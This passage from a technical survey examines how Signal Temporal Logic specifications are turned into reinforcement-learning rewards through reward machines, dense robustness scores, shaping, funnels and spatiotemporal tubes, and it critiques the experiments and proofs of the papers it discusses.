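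The agent's next position is 3.8, well inside the region, but 0.3 time units have passed and the second clock is at 1.2. The 0.1 remaining in that entry moves to l₄, which it can never leave. From then on, the agent can earn at most 0.09 per step, although all three of its observed positions were inside the region. With hard predicates, it would have earned 0.1 each time.

The softened machine gives the agent a reason to keep away from the boundary. Bozkurt and colleagues prefer this to maximizing expected robustness, which can favour policies that often fail. The designer has to choose how much noise to assume, and assuming more makes the agent give up more of its real chance of success for a wider margin.

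### What a high return proves

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that if a policy earns the maximum expected return of 1, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a policy can satisfy the formula on every run and still earn less than 1, like the agent that stayed inside the region but too close to its edge.

The condition is also strict, because a return of exactly 1 requires the full reward at every step, including the first. If the agent must first travel to some region, the automaton cannot accept until it arrives, so even a perfect policy earns slightly less than 1 and the theorem does not apply to it.

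When the return is below 1, it does not always rank policies by how often they complete the task, because each "and" splits the probability between its parts. Suppose a task has two requirements. One policy meets both in 60 per cent of its runs and neither in the rest. Another always meets the first requirement and meets the second in half of its runs. Ignoring the time taken, the first policy has a return of 0.6 and the second 0.75. An agent that maximizes return will choose the second policy, although it completes the whole task in only half of its runs.

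The partial credit may still make learning easier, because an agent that meets one requirement gets some reward before it learns to meet the other. Aksaray and colleagues found the same trade-off with robustness.

Choices at an "or" cause another gap because the agent has to commit before it knows how the run will continue. If it guesses wrong, it loses reward on a run that satisfies the formula. For some automata, the best policy avoids this loss, but Bozkurt and colleagues know of no proof that every STL formula has such an automaton.

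### Testing the reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments: cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole; Reacher and Pusher, which have a robot arm; Fetch, which has a robotic manipulator; and Adroit, which has a robotic hand. In each, the formula concerns a single number x, such as the horizontal position of the cart or the hand, which they rescaled so that it starts near 0.

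The task has two versions. In the partial version, the agent has to reach x > 3 and afterwards x < −3, while staying between −6 and 6 throughout. The full version also requires the agent to be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps each time it has been in one of the two target regions. The highest possible robustness is 1.5, which the agent can reach by turning round at 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between the edge of each target and the safety limit.

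All agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy through small updates. They trained for 400,000 steps with five random seeds, in episodes of up to 500 steps. Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' own rewards, so the cart-pole agent, for example, no longer received a reward for keeping the pole upright.

The competing agents had more general kinds of memory. Three received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal along with the current observation. A fourth had a recurrent network, which learns what to carry over from one step to the next. All four received the robustness of the run so far as their reward at every step.

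On the partial task, the agents with reward machines soon satisfied the formula in every test episode. They had higher satisfaction rates than the competing agents everywhere except in Fetch, where the competing agents matched them. On the full task, the competing agents did much worse than before, while those with reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. In Fetch, the added deadline even improved the results of the agents with reward machines, perhaps because it gave them more frequent feedback.

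A version of the reward machine with hard predicates satisfied the formulas about as often as the softened one, but usually with smaller margins. This fits the purpose of the softening. In these experiments, a target counted in full only once the agent was one unit inside it, and the agent began to lose probability one unit before the safety limit. These settings steer the agent towards the stretch between 4 and 5, where the best turning point lies.

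The complete method beats agents that use past observations and robustness, but the results do not show which part of it is responsible. The agents with reward machines differed from the others in both memory and reward. Testing an agent with the automaton's memory and a robustness reward, or one with past observations and the automaton's reward, would have separated the two effects.

Bozkurt and colleagues published the results as learning curves smoothed with a filter that takes the maximum of neighbouring values before averaging. Taking the maximum raises every curve and hides brief collapses in performance. They also used a single discount factor of 0.99 throughout, although their theory uses two.

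### How far the test reaches

The method covers all of STL in principle, but the experiments used only a small part of it. Bozkurt and colleagues built ordinary automata for the order of the visits and the safety limits, and used the timed automaton only for the 30-step deadline. They did not test translating the whole formula into one automaton.

The deadline is an easy case because the agent meets all open deadlines at once when it returns to the centre. Only the oldest one matters, so a single counter for the steps since the oldest unanswered visit would have been enough. The parcel task, in which a visit to B meets some deadlines and leaves others open, would have been a better test of the list. It would also have shown how well a neural network handles an input made up of many clocks.

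The list needs a maximum length because a neural network needs an input of fixed size. In the experiments, the maximum was 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards any new entry along with its probability, which has the same effect on the reward as a failure.

In the full task, each step the agent spends in a target region adds an entry with its own deadline to the list. If finished entries stay in the list, an agent that spends 49 steps in the target regions fills it and loses reward for any further visit, even if it always returns in time. If the machine removed finished entries, about 30 entries would be enough, since no deadline stays open for longer than 30 steps. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest removing them, provided that the machine first accounts for the reward they would still have earned. They also suggest merging neighbouring clock values into intervals, which would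 help when the time between observations is much shorter than the deadlines in the formula.

Without a cap, the list has no maximum length in general, because observations can come at any real-valued time and any number of them can fall within one deadline. Bozkurt and colleagues think any method would face this problem unless it limits how often the agent observes its environment.

### Formulas inside a hand-built machine

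An April 2026 preprint by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also combines reward machines with STL, but in a different way. The designer draws the reward machine by hand, and STL formulas label its transitions. When a formula's robustness interval triggers an event, the machine changes state and outputs the reward for that transition. Several machines can run in parallel, with their rewards combined in a weighted sum.

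Gómez Ruiz and colleagues avoid translating whole formulas because the resulting automata tend to be large and difficult to interpret. A person can see from their machine which stage of the task the agent has reached. But they do not derive the rewards from a specification, so no theorem connects the highest return with completing the task. The designer has to get both the stages and the reward amounts right.

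In the simplest of their three tests, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key and open a door. The machine has three states: no key, key, and door open. They trained five agents with the machine and five with plain PPO on each of seven grid sizes:

| Grid | Mean reward with machine | Mean reward, plain PPO | Plain runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.949 | 0.176 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 5 of 5 |
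| 8 × 8 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.977 | 0.782 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.972 | 0.775 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.978 | 0.393 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.979 | 0.197 | 1 of 5 |

The last column is inferred from the means and standard deviations, which are consistent with each plain run either solving the task or scoring zero. By the same reasoning, all 35 runs with the machine succeeded. Plain PPO did as badly on the smallest grid as on the largest, so size alone does not explain its failures. With only five runs per grid, chance could have affected the results considerably.

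The comparison also shows little about STL. The two formulas specify only that the agent has the key at some point, and that it has the key and opens the door. Ordinary true-or-false labels could replace them. The machine can reward the agent for picking up the key, whereas the plain agent receives no reward until the door is open. That alone could explain the difference in their results.

In the second test, which uses timing, a cart with a pole on it has to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there without dropping the pole. The reward is 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart has reached A, and 10 for each step in B. Some agents never learned to go to B, because they could collect 2 per step on the left without risking the pole.

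Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a second machine, which ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

eventually[100,200] always[0,300] (x < 0)

In the task, a cart must stay on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. Ten agents trained with the machine and ten without it. All ten that had the machine eventually collected a reward of about 3,000 per episode, which means they completed the task. Some of the others remained at about 800 and usually reached only A.

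The effect is surprisingly large for such a mild penalty. The formula cannot become true before step 400, and the episode ends at step 500 anyway, so a stuck agent loses at most 100 steps at 2 points each. The formula has a horizon of 500 steps, although Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short horizons for events. With ten runs per group, part of the difference may be luck.

Their third test is a simulated highway, on which the agent should drive fast, avoid collisions and prefer the right lane. Short formulas trigger rewards and penalties, for instance when the car has followed another too closely for 10 steps in a row. Longer formulas, with a horizon of 100 steps, serve only to evaluate the agent, over 100 test episodes after every 100,000 training steps. The agents improved under every reward setting tried, and changing the reward value for leaving the right lane changed how often they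 satisfied the formula for staying in it.

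## Turning robustness into a reward at every step

An agent that remembers enough of its past still needs a reward to learn from. The simplest option is to compute the robustness of the whole run when it ends and use that as the reward. This reward matches the formula, but it scores hundreds of actions together without showing which of them helped. Rewards at every step give the agent more to learn from, but the behaviour that maximizes their sum may not satisfy the formula.

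### One score for the whole run

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) gave the agent a single score per run. They wrote their tasks in Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (TLTL), a relative of STL whose operators need no time limits. Their example is a robot that puts a beer in the fridge. They argue that in STL the designer would have to set a time limit for each step, and that a limit too short for the robot's hardware would make the formula impossible to satisfy, even though the robot can do the job. TLTL also has a "then" operator, where "φ then ψ" means that ψ holds at some point and φ held at least once before it. Robustness is again computed from minima and maxima.

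Their learning algorithm, relative entropy policy search, runs the current policy several times. It gives run i, with robustness Rᵢ, a weight proportional to e^(Rᵢ/η), and moves the policy towards the weighted average of the runs. The constant η limits how far one update can change the policy. With η = 0.5, three runs with robustness −1, 0 and 0.5 get weights of about 3.5, 26 and 70.5 per cent. The algorithm needs no reward before the end of a run. The policy has separate parameters for every time step, so it can act differently early and late in a run without storing history.

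In the first task, a simulated arm with three joints had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. If d is the distance from the hand to the goal, the formula is

eventually always (d < 0.2) and always (outside both obstacles)

In a finite run, the robustness of "eventually always" is the margin at the last step, because every final stretch of the run includes that step. The reward is therefore the smaller of two numbers: 0.2 minus the final distance to the goal, and the smallest clearance from an obstacle during the run. In the second task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, and avoid three obstacles.

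Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. One gave 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and in the second task it gave 5 for the right order and −5 for the wrong order. The other was a weighted sum of distances to goals and obstacles, with weights chosen by grid search. Each agent trained for 200 updates on the first task and 500 on the second, with 20 or 30 runs per update (the paper gives both numbers) and four random seeds.

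On the first task, the tuned sum of distances did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness was clearly better, and the reward that gave fixed amounts produced no useful policy. However, Li and colleagues judged all the agents by robustness, which favours the agent trained to maximize it.

Their test on a real robot used a more independent measure, which was whether a Baxter robot could put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required it to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep its gripper closed until then and keep it open afterwards. Training took 80 updates of 10 runs, each about six seconds long, or roughly 80 minutes of movement. The policy succeeded in all 10 test trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward with three tuned weights never learned when to open the gripper.

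The printed robustness formula for this task mistakenly scores "avoid the table and the toaster" by the larger of the two clearances instead of the smaller. As written, it would let the arm pass through the toaster without penalty as long as the arm stayed clear of the table.

Li and colleagues see an advantage in masking, where a single moment or condition determines the score. An agent can raise its score only by improving whatever is currently worst, so it concentrates on that. But this works only if the margins are on comparable scales, so they had to rescale by hand the gripper's position, which ranged from 0 to 100.

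### Scoring a short stretch at a time

A single score at the end treats all the states in a run alike. In 2019, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, proposed scoring short slices of the run instead. Their method applies to formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ". It drops the outer operator and gives the state at time t the reward

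r_t = ρ(φ, t), computed from the samples between t and the end of the slice

The agent has to wait until the slice is complete, and then receives a reward for every state in it.

The earlier example signal had the margins −1, 1, −2, −3, 0.5 and −1. With the formula "always eventually[0,2] (s ≥ 5)" and a slice that ends at time 3, the rewards are as follows:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
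| Margin | −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Reward from the slice | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Robustness of "eventually" on the full signal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two states get negative rewards only because the slice ends before the signal rises again at time 4. If the slice had started one step later, the state at time 2 would have received 0.5. The reward for a state therefore depends partly on where the program cuts the run.

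Balakrishnan and Deshmukh first tested the method on the cart-pole. The usual reward pays 1 per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. An agent can collect it while the cart drifts slowly towards the edge until the episode ends. Their formula, with v for the cart's velocity, θ for the pole's angle and x for the cart's position, is

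always (eventually (|v| < 0.01) and |θ| < 2° and |x| < 0.5)

Both agents used a version of Q-learning with neural networks, and the slices were 15 steps long. In episodes of up to 500 steps, the agent with the STL reward kept the pole up longer from early in training. The formula also sets tighter limits than the usual reward, which may explain some of the improvement. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh argue that adding these limits to the usual reward would leave too few rewarded states, but they did not include an agent trained that way in the comparison.

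In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to come within 5 centimetres of a goal within 5 seconds, while turning at no more than 5 degrees per second. The hand-written reward used for comparison was a weighted sum of distance, tilt, turning speed and velocity. The simulation ran at 200 steps per second and each slice had 100 samples, so it covered half a second. The 5-second deadline therefore had no effect on the reward, because any deadline of half a second or more would have produced the same numbers. The discount factor of 0.95 per step shortened the agent's effective horizon further, because a reward one second away counted for only about 0.000035 of its value.

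Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that the agent with the STL reward learned faster and reached a higher normalized reward. But each agent's curve shows the reward it was trained on, so a higher curve does not mean the quadrotor flew better. They also do not report how often the complete formula held in either test.

### Timed and untimed formulas

*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) introduces STLGym, a tool that uses the monitoring library RTAMT to generate a reward automatically from an STL formula. Users can set it to give either one final score or a score at every step.

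In an example from the *STLGym* documentation, a pendulum's angle θ must stay within 1 radian of zero and its angular velocity ω must stay below 10 radians per second in magnitude. The example turns on dense rewards and sets the horizon to 1. If the horizon counts samples, the reward at each step is the smaller of 1 − |θ| and 10 − |ω|. At 0.3 radians and 4 radians per second, the reward is 0.7.

One sample is enough here because the formula applies an untimed "always" to a condition on the present state, so the margin can be computed for each sample separately. A timed formula such as "eventually[0,15] charger" needs 16 samples taken one minute apart. If the program scored it on one sample, the requirement would become "be at the charger now", and the robot would lose reward whenever it left to do its work.

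Designers can also split a requirement into several specifications, each with its own weight. This reduces masking, but if the program adds the weighted scores, a large margin in one specification can outweigh a violation of another. Suppose the pendulum is at 1.2 radians and moves at 4 radians per second. The margins are −0.2 for angle and 6 for speed, so their sum is 5.8 even though the pendulum is outside its angle limit. The weight on the angle would have to be more than 30 times the weight on the speed to make the total negative.

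Hamilton and colleagues report that agents trained with STLGym satisfy their specifications better than agents trained with traditional rewards. The case studies in Hamilton's dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), use a pendulum and a cart-pole. In them, Hamilton compares sparse with dense rewards, retrains an agent for a new goal and includes one timed specification.

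### When the sum prefers a failure

Dense rewards can change the task even when every individual score is correct. Take the formula

always[0,5] eventually[0,1] (s ≥ 5)

which means that s must reach 5 at least once in every two consecutive samples. Here are two signals and the robustness of "eventually" in each of the six windows:

| | Samples | Window scores | Sum | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
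| Run A | 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Run B | 8, 8, 8, 4, 4, 8, 8 | 3, 3, 3, −1, 3, 3 | 14 | −1 |

Run B violates the formula because both samples in its fourth window are 4. Its total reward is still more than twice run A's, because its large margins elsewhere outweigh the failure. An agent that maximizes the sum would choose run B.

"Eventually" has the opposite problem. Suppose the agent has to reach a goal once. A run that passes through the goal with margins of −3, −2, −1, 1, −1 and −2 gets a total reward of −8. A run that stays just outside the goal, with a margin of −0.5 at all six steps, gets a higher total of −3 without ever completing the task.

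If the program replaced each score with its sign, run A would earn 6 and run B would earn 4, which ranks them correctly. But the agent would lose the partial credit that made robustness attractive. When outcomes are random, the number of failed windows can also be a poor guide to the probability that at least one window fails, as with the exponential rewards of the τ-MDP.

### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

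A designer can add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. The method, called potential-based reward shaping, comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designer picks a function Φ of the agent's state, called the potential, and adds a bonus to the reward for each move from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the discounted bonuses over a run, every potential between the first and last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total bonus for a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T is therefore γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 at the end of every run, the total is −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the agent's actions, so the bonuses can speed up learning without changing how policies rank.

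We can apply this to runs A and B by giving the agent the robustness of the whole run at the end and using the latest window score as the potential. There is no discounting, and the potential is 0 before the first window and after the last:

| | Bonuses | Sum of bonuses | Final robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run B | 3, 0, 0, −4, 4, 0, −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

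Run A now scores higher. The agent also learns about the failure in run B when it happens, from the bonus of −4, instead of at the end.

If the program doesn't set the final potential to 0 when it computes the last bonus, run A keeps an extra 1 and run B an extra 3. Both runs then total 2, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that satisfies the formula.

The guarantee has two other conditions. The underlying reward must already represent the task, because shaping preserves any faults in that reward. The potential must also depend only on the agent's state, so an agent that uses window scores needs the window, or an equivalent memory, in its state. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh mention the guarantee but do not use it, noting that potential-based shaping adjusts an existing reward, whereas they want to construct the reward from the formula.

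An automaton can provide the memory and the potential. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) proposes potential-based rewards for symbolic automata, which can read real-valued signals and represent time-bounded temporal logic formulas. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli generate a stream of rewards from a quantitative version of LTL for finite runs. They also aim to avoid the sparse rewards that make long tasks hard to learn.

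### Smoothing and averaging

Because of masking, even a score for the whole run usually has a gradient of zero at every sample but one. Smoothed robustness spreads the gradient over more samples. The log-sum-exp function from the τ-MDP is one way to do this. If it replaces the maximum, the gradient with respect to sample i is

e^(βxᵢ) / (e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

For margins of −1, 1 and 0.5, the gradient of the exact maximum is 0, 1 and 0. The gradient of log-sum-exp is about 0.08, 0.57 and 0.35 with β = 1, and about 0.00004, 0.92 and 0.08 with β = 5. A β large enough to make the score accurate therefore also brings back most of the masking.

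A positive score no longer guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula. Log-sum-exp overestimates a maximum, so "eventually" can get a positive score when it is false. For example, three margins of −0.1 with β = 5 score about 0.12. For "always", it underestimates the minimum, so three margins of 0.1 score about −0.12 although the formula holds. A positive score therefore still guarantees satisfaction if the formula combines predicates using only "and" and "always". For a single "eventually" over n samples, a score guarantees satisfaction only if it exceeds (log n)/β, which is about 0.22 in this example.

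A weighted average of the margins, with the fractions above as weights, can also replace the maximum. An average never exceeds the largest value, so a positive result means at least one margin is positive. If the designer uses this average for "or" and "eventually" and log-sum-exp for "and" and "always", and applies "not" only to predicates, a positive score guarantees that the signal satisfies the whole formula. A signal that narrowly satisfies the formula can still get a negative score.

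The weighted average can fall when a margin improves. For margins of −1, 1 and 0.5 and β = 1, the average is 0.671. If the worst margin improves from −1 to −0.9, the average falls to 0.665, because the improved sample is still far below the average and now has a larger weight. An optimizer following the gradient would push this sample further from the goal.

Plain averaging gives every sample the same influence, so no moment is masked, but a positive average doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met. Run B violates it, yet its six window scores average 2.33, while run A's average 1. A two-case rule for "always" makes the sign reliable. It averages the margins if all of them are positive, and otherwise counts every positive margin as 0 before averaging. Run A then scores 1 and run B −0.17. However, the score jumps when a margin crosses zero. Margins of 1, 1 and 0.01 score 0.67, but if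 the last one drops to −0.01, the score falls to −0.003.

Using products avoids the jump. In their cart-pole experiment, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used a version of robustness with values between 0 and 1, in which multiplication replaces the minimum and addition replaces the maximum. If 0 means false, a product is positive only when all its factors are positive, and it shrinks smoothly as any factor approaches 0. But a single 0 makes the whole product 0, so the score is the same whether one condition fails or several do.

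Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, also propose new rules for robustness to generate rewards in real time. More recently, Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues (2026) applied STL to four-legged robots in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They specify different gaits through STL constraints, including safety bounds and gait synchronization, because hand-crafted rewards give little explicit control over how the robot walks.

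The benefit of a smoother gradient depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and PPO don't differentiate the reward, so smoothing helps them only by making more of the agent's actions affect the score. Following the gradient of robustness back to an action also requires calculating how the action changes later states, which requires a differentiable model of the environment.

With such a model, the derivative has to be correct. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues formally define a smooth version of STL and prove that it is sound and that its derivative function is correct. They generate the program automatically from this formal definition, which removes a step where a programmer could introduce errors.

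### Learning a model and scoring its predictions

If the agent can predict the effects of its actions, it can compute the robustness of a whole trajectory before it acts, and no longer needs a reward at every step. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) first record how the system responds to random actions. They then train a neural network to predict the change in state from the current state and action, by minimizing the squared error.

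The trained network replaces the known dynamics that a mixed-integer planner requires. At every step, an optimizer called CMA-ES samples many sequences of H actions. The network predicts the trajectory for each sequence, and a monitor computes its robustness. CMA-ES then samples new sequences closer to those with the highest robustness. After a few rounds, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the state it reaches. CMA-ES doesn't need the gradient of the robustness, so the monitor can use exact minima and maxima.

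The random actions do not have to complete the task, as long as they show how the system responds. The same network can also be used with a new formula without further training, whereas an agent trained on a reward would have to learn a new policy.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, using formulas whose operators have no time limits. On the cart-pole task, the formula required the cart to stay within 0.1 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. With a prediction horizon of 10 steps, the agent came close to the highest possible robustness, 0.1. It also consistently earned the full 200 points under the environment's usual reward, although it was not trained on that reward.

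The results for the other four tasks are averages over 30 runs. The last column multiplies the number of optimizer rounds, the number of sequences per round and the number of steps per sequence:

| Task | Requirement | Training runs | Steps predicted | Robustness | Network predictions per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | eventually reach the hilltop | 2,000 | 50 | 0.047 ± 0.001 | 100,000 |
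| Robot arm | eventually be within 0.1 of a point | 2,000 | 10 | 0.067 ± 0.006 | 35,000 |
| Cruise control | eventually always keep a distance of 15 to 50 | 400 | 2 | 7.68 ± 5.47 | 7,000 |
| Parking | eventually be within 0.02 of a spot | 400 | 5 | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 125 |

The mean robustness is positive on every task, and the robot arm reached its goal in all runs. On the mountain car, an agent counts as successful if its usual reward averages at least 90. Kapoor and colleagues write that their controller achieves this, but the average in their table is 89.06. They describe the robustness for cruise control as consistently positive, but the spread of 5.47 around a mean of 7.68 suggests that some runs came close to the limit.

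Planning takes the most computation. A trained policy needs one pass through its network to choose an action, while the mountain car's planner needs 100,000 predictions. A graphics processor can evaluate many sequences at once, but the 50 steps within each sequence must be computed in order. The experiments show that the method works, but Kapoor and colleagues do not report run times or compare it with other learning algorithms, so its savings are unknown.

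The number of predicted steps also limits which tasks the planner can solve. The mountain car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first roll backwards to gain speed. A prediction that ended before the car came forward again would give rolling backwards a low score. Fifty steps are enough here, but to plan an hour of the charging robot's work at one step per second, the network would have to predict 3,600 steps, and every error would carry over into the next prediction.

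Cruise control needs to look only two steps ahead because its formula, "eventually always", again depends only on the last predicted state. At each moment, the planner aims for a distance near the middle of the allowed range two steps later. The network predicts a single outcome for each action, roughly the average one. Kapoor and colleagues think this was sufficient because the noise in their simulations did not change over time. Averages can mislead when outcomes differ sharply. For example, if a gust may blow a drone left or right of its path, the average prediction is that it flies straight through the gap ahead.

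Their planner also scores only the predicted future. This works for the five tasks, but not for every STL formula. Suppose a robot must satisfy "eventually (A and eventually B)". Once it has left A, the predicted trajectory no longer includes that visit, so the formula again requires A before B, and the robot may return to A. Adding the recorded past to the start of each prediction before scoring it would solve this, and the planner would only have to store the history of the current run.

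## Fixing the timetable before learning starts

The charging robot needs a memory because its formula leaves the exact charging times open. Suppose the designer decides in advance that the robot must be at the charger at minutes 15, 30 and 45. Every 15-minute window in the formula contains at least one of these times, so a robot that is at the charger at all three times and avoids the stairwell completes the task. It no longer has to know when it last charged, only which cell it is in and what time it is.

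With 20 cells and 61 possible times, the agent has 1,220 states, compared with 5,120 using flags and up to 21 billion using stored histories. With one-second steps, it has about 72,000 states, compared with about 16 million using flags.

The timetable is stricter than the formula, though. Under the formula, a robot that passes the charger at minute 10 could wait until minute 26 to charge again, but under the timetable it must still return at minute 15.

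### A bound that rises over time

*Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap, 2022) sets the timetable with a funnel, a lower bound on robustness that rises over time. Funnels come from control theory, where engineers use them to derive controllers with formal guarantees for certain types of system.

Let ρ(t) be the margin at time t of the condition inside a timed operator, such as s − 5 in "always[10,20] (s ≥ 5)". The agent has to keep

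ρ(t) > ρ_max − γ(t), where γ(t) = (γ₀ − γ_∞) e^(−lt) + γ_∞

Here ρ_max is the largest possible margin and γ₀ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible margins. The designer picks γ_∞, a small positive number, and a time t* at which the bound reaches zero, which determines l. (The paper says that γ itself reaches zero at t*, but its formula for l makes the bound zero, as the method requires.)

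Suppose s always lies between 0 and 10, γ_∞ is 1 and t* is 10. The bound then rises as follows:

| Time | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the margin | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Lower bound on s | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7.2 |

The reward at each step is the margin minus the bound. At time 5, an agent at s = 4 receives a reward of 1 even though it has not yet reached s = 5, while an agent at s = 2 receives −1. This reward depends only on the current sample and the time, unlike the windowed robustness rewards of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh.

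For "always[a,b]", t* equals a, while for "eventually[a,b]" the designer can choose any t* between a and b. Because the bound keeps rising after t*, an agent inside the funnel must stay in the region it has reached until the interval ends, even though "eventually" does not require this.

The method also covers "eventually always" and any number of timed requirements joined by "and". If the requirements come one after another, the funnel restarts for each. If they overlap, the reward is the smallest of their separate rewards. The conditions inside the timed operators can contain "or", but "or" cannot join the timed requirements themselves. The method does not cover "until" or "always eventually", so the designer would have to rewrite the charging task as separate appointments.

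### What the funnel contributes

The funnel's part of the reward, γ(t) − ρ_max, depends only on time. If every episode has the same length, it adds the same total to every policy's return, so rewarding the agent with the plain margin ρ(t) would give the same optimal policy, whatever t* the designer chose. The timetable then affects the optimal policy only through when the reward switches from one condition to the next. The funnel can change the optimal policy if episodes end early. It can also do so if requirements overlap, because the smallest reward then depends on how the two bounds compare.

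One experiment seems to contradict this. A simulated wheeled robot had to stay near one point from step 900 to step 1,300, and near another from step 1,600 to step 2,000. It learned the task with the funnel but not with the plain margin. Since both rewards have the same optimal policy over full-length episodes, the funnel probably helped the learning process. It keeps the early rewards close to zero, while the plain margin is strongly negative at first if the robot is far from its target. The smaller numbers may be easier for a neural network to fit. Saxena and colleagues show only one trajectory for each reward, so chance could also explain the difference.

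They also compared their method with the flags of Venkataraman and colleagues on a task where the robot had to stay within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps. The funnel achieved a robustness of 0.938 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.102 for flags, and both methods took about 237 minutes. This task involves no scheduling, so the result mainly shows the benefit of rewarding the margin, which flags do not record.

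In other tests, a pendulum had to hold three positions in turn, a robot arm had to visit two points, and a cup had to catch a ball, release it and catch it again. Saxena and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real wheeled robot. Their plots show the agents meeting the requirements, but the researchers do not report satisfaction rates and acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. The printed margin for the pendulum uses the smaller of its angle and speed errors instead of the larger, so a pendulum swinging fast through the right angle would count as still.

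### From a bound to a tube

Whereas a funnel restricts a single number, the margin, Jagabathula and colleagues restrict the state itself. Their spatiotemporal tube assigns a region Γ(t) of the state space to every time t. The tube is valid for a formula if every signal that stays inside Γ(t) at every time has positive robustness. An agent that stays in a valid tube therefore satisfies the formula without evaluating it.

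The region can be a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), or a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The reward for a ball is

k (r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖)

where x is the agent's state, k is a positive constant and the double bars denote distance. It is positive inside the tube, negative outside and largest at the centre. For a box, the program computes the distance to the nearer limit in each coordinate, counts it as negative outside the limits, and adds up the weighted results. A large margin in one coordinate can therefore outweigh a violation in another.

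The agent's state includes the time. It learns with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. The policy can only output actions within the robot's physical limits.

Like the funnel, the tube's radius depends only on time, so it adds the same total to every policy's return in episodes of fixed length. The agent therefore learns to minimize its total distance from the centre, however wide the tube is. The same is true of boxes, because the distance to the nearer limit is half the width minus the distance from the middle.

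This matters where the tube narrows, for example beside an obstacle. Suppose the radius is 2 for nine steps and 0.5 for one step:

| | Distance from centre, wide part | Distance from centre, narrow part | Stays in the tube | Total reward with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | 14.5 |
| Run B | 0 | 1 | no | 17.5 |

Run B earns more reward than run A even though it leaves the tube at the one place where precision matters. Dividing the distance by the radius would make errors in the narrow part count more, but run B would still earn more, 8 against 7.4. Its lead would fall from about 21 per cent to 8.

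### Building the tube

Jagabathula and colleagues take their tubes from two earlier papers that use them with controllers derived from equations, without learning. The first, *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025), describes each limit of a box by a polynomial in time. An optimizer chooses the coefficients so that the robustness is positive at a finite set of sample points in the tube. As with the sampled signals of Fainekos and Pappas, the margin at the samples must exceed the largest possible change between them. For a spacecraft task, the smallest margin was 0.31, just above the largest possible change of 0.3.

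The second paper, *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025), uses balls, which have fewer unknown coefficients than boxes. On two tasks with "eventually always", balls took about half a second, boxes took 4.9 and 8.7 seconds, and a mixed-integer planner took 46 and 85 seconds. Boxes took only 0.2 and 0.3 seconds on simplified versions without nesting or obstacles.

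The proof that these tubes are valid has a gap. It checks signals that keep the same relative position in the tube throughout, such as a signal that always stays halfway between the centre and the upper edge. It then concludes that every signal inside the tube satisfies the formula. Suppose the tube always runs from −1 to 1 and the formula is

always (s ≥ −0.5) or always (s ≤ 0.5)

A signal that keeps its relative position in this tube is constant, and every constant signal scores at least 0.5. But a signal that moves from −1 to 1 stays in the tube and violates both halves of the formula. A requirement such as "eventually A" avoids this problem if the whole cross-section of the tube lies inside A at some scheduled time.

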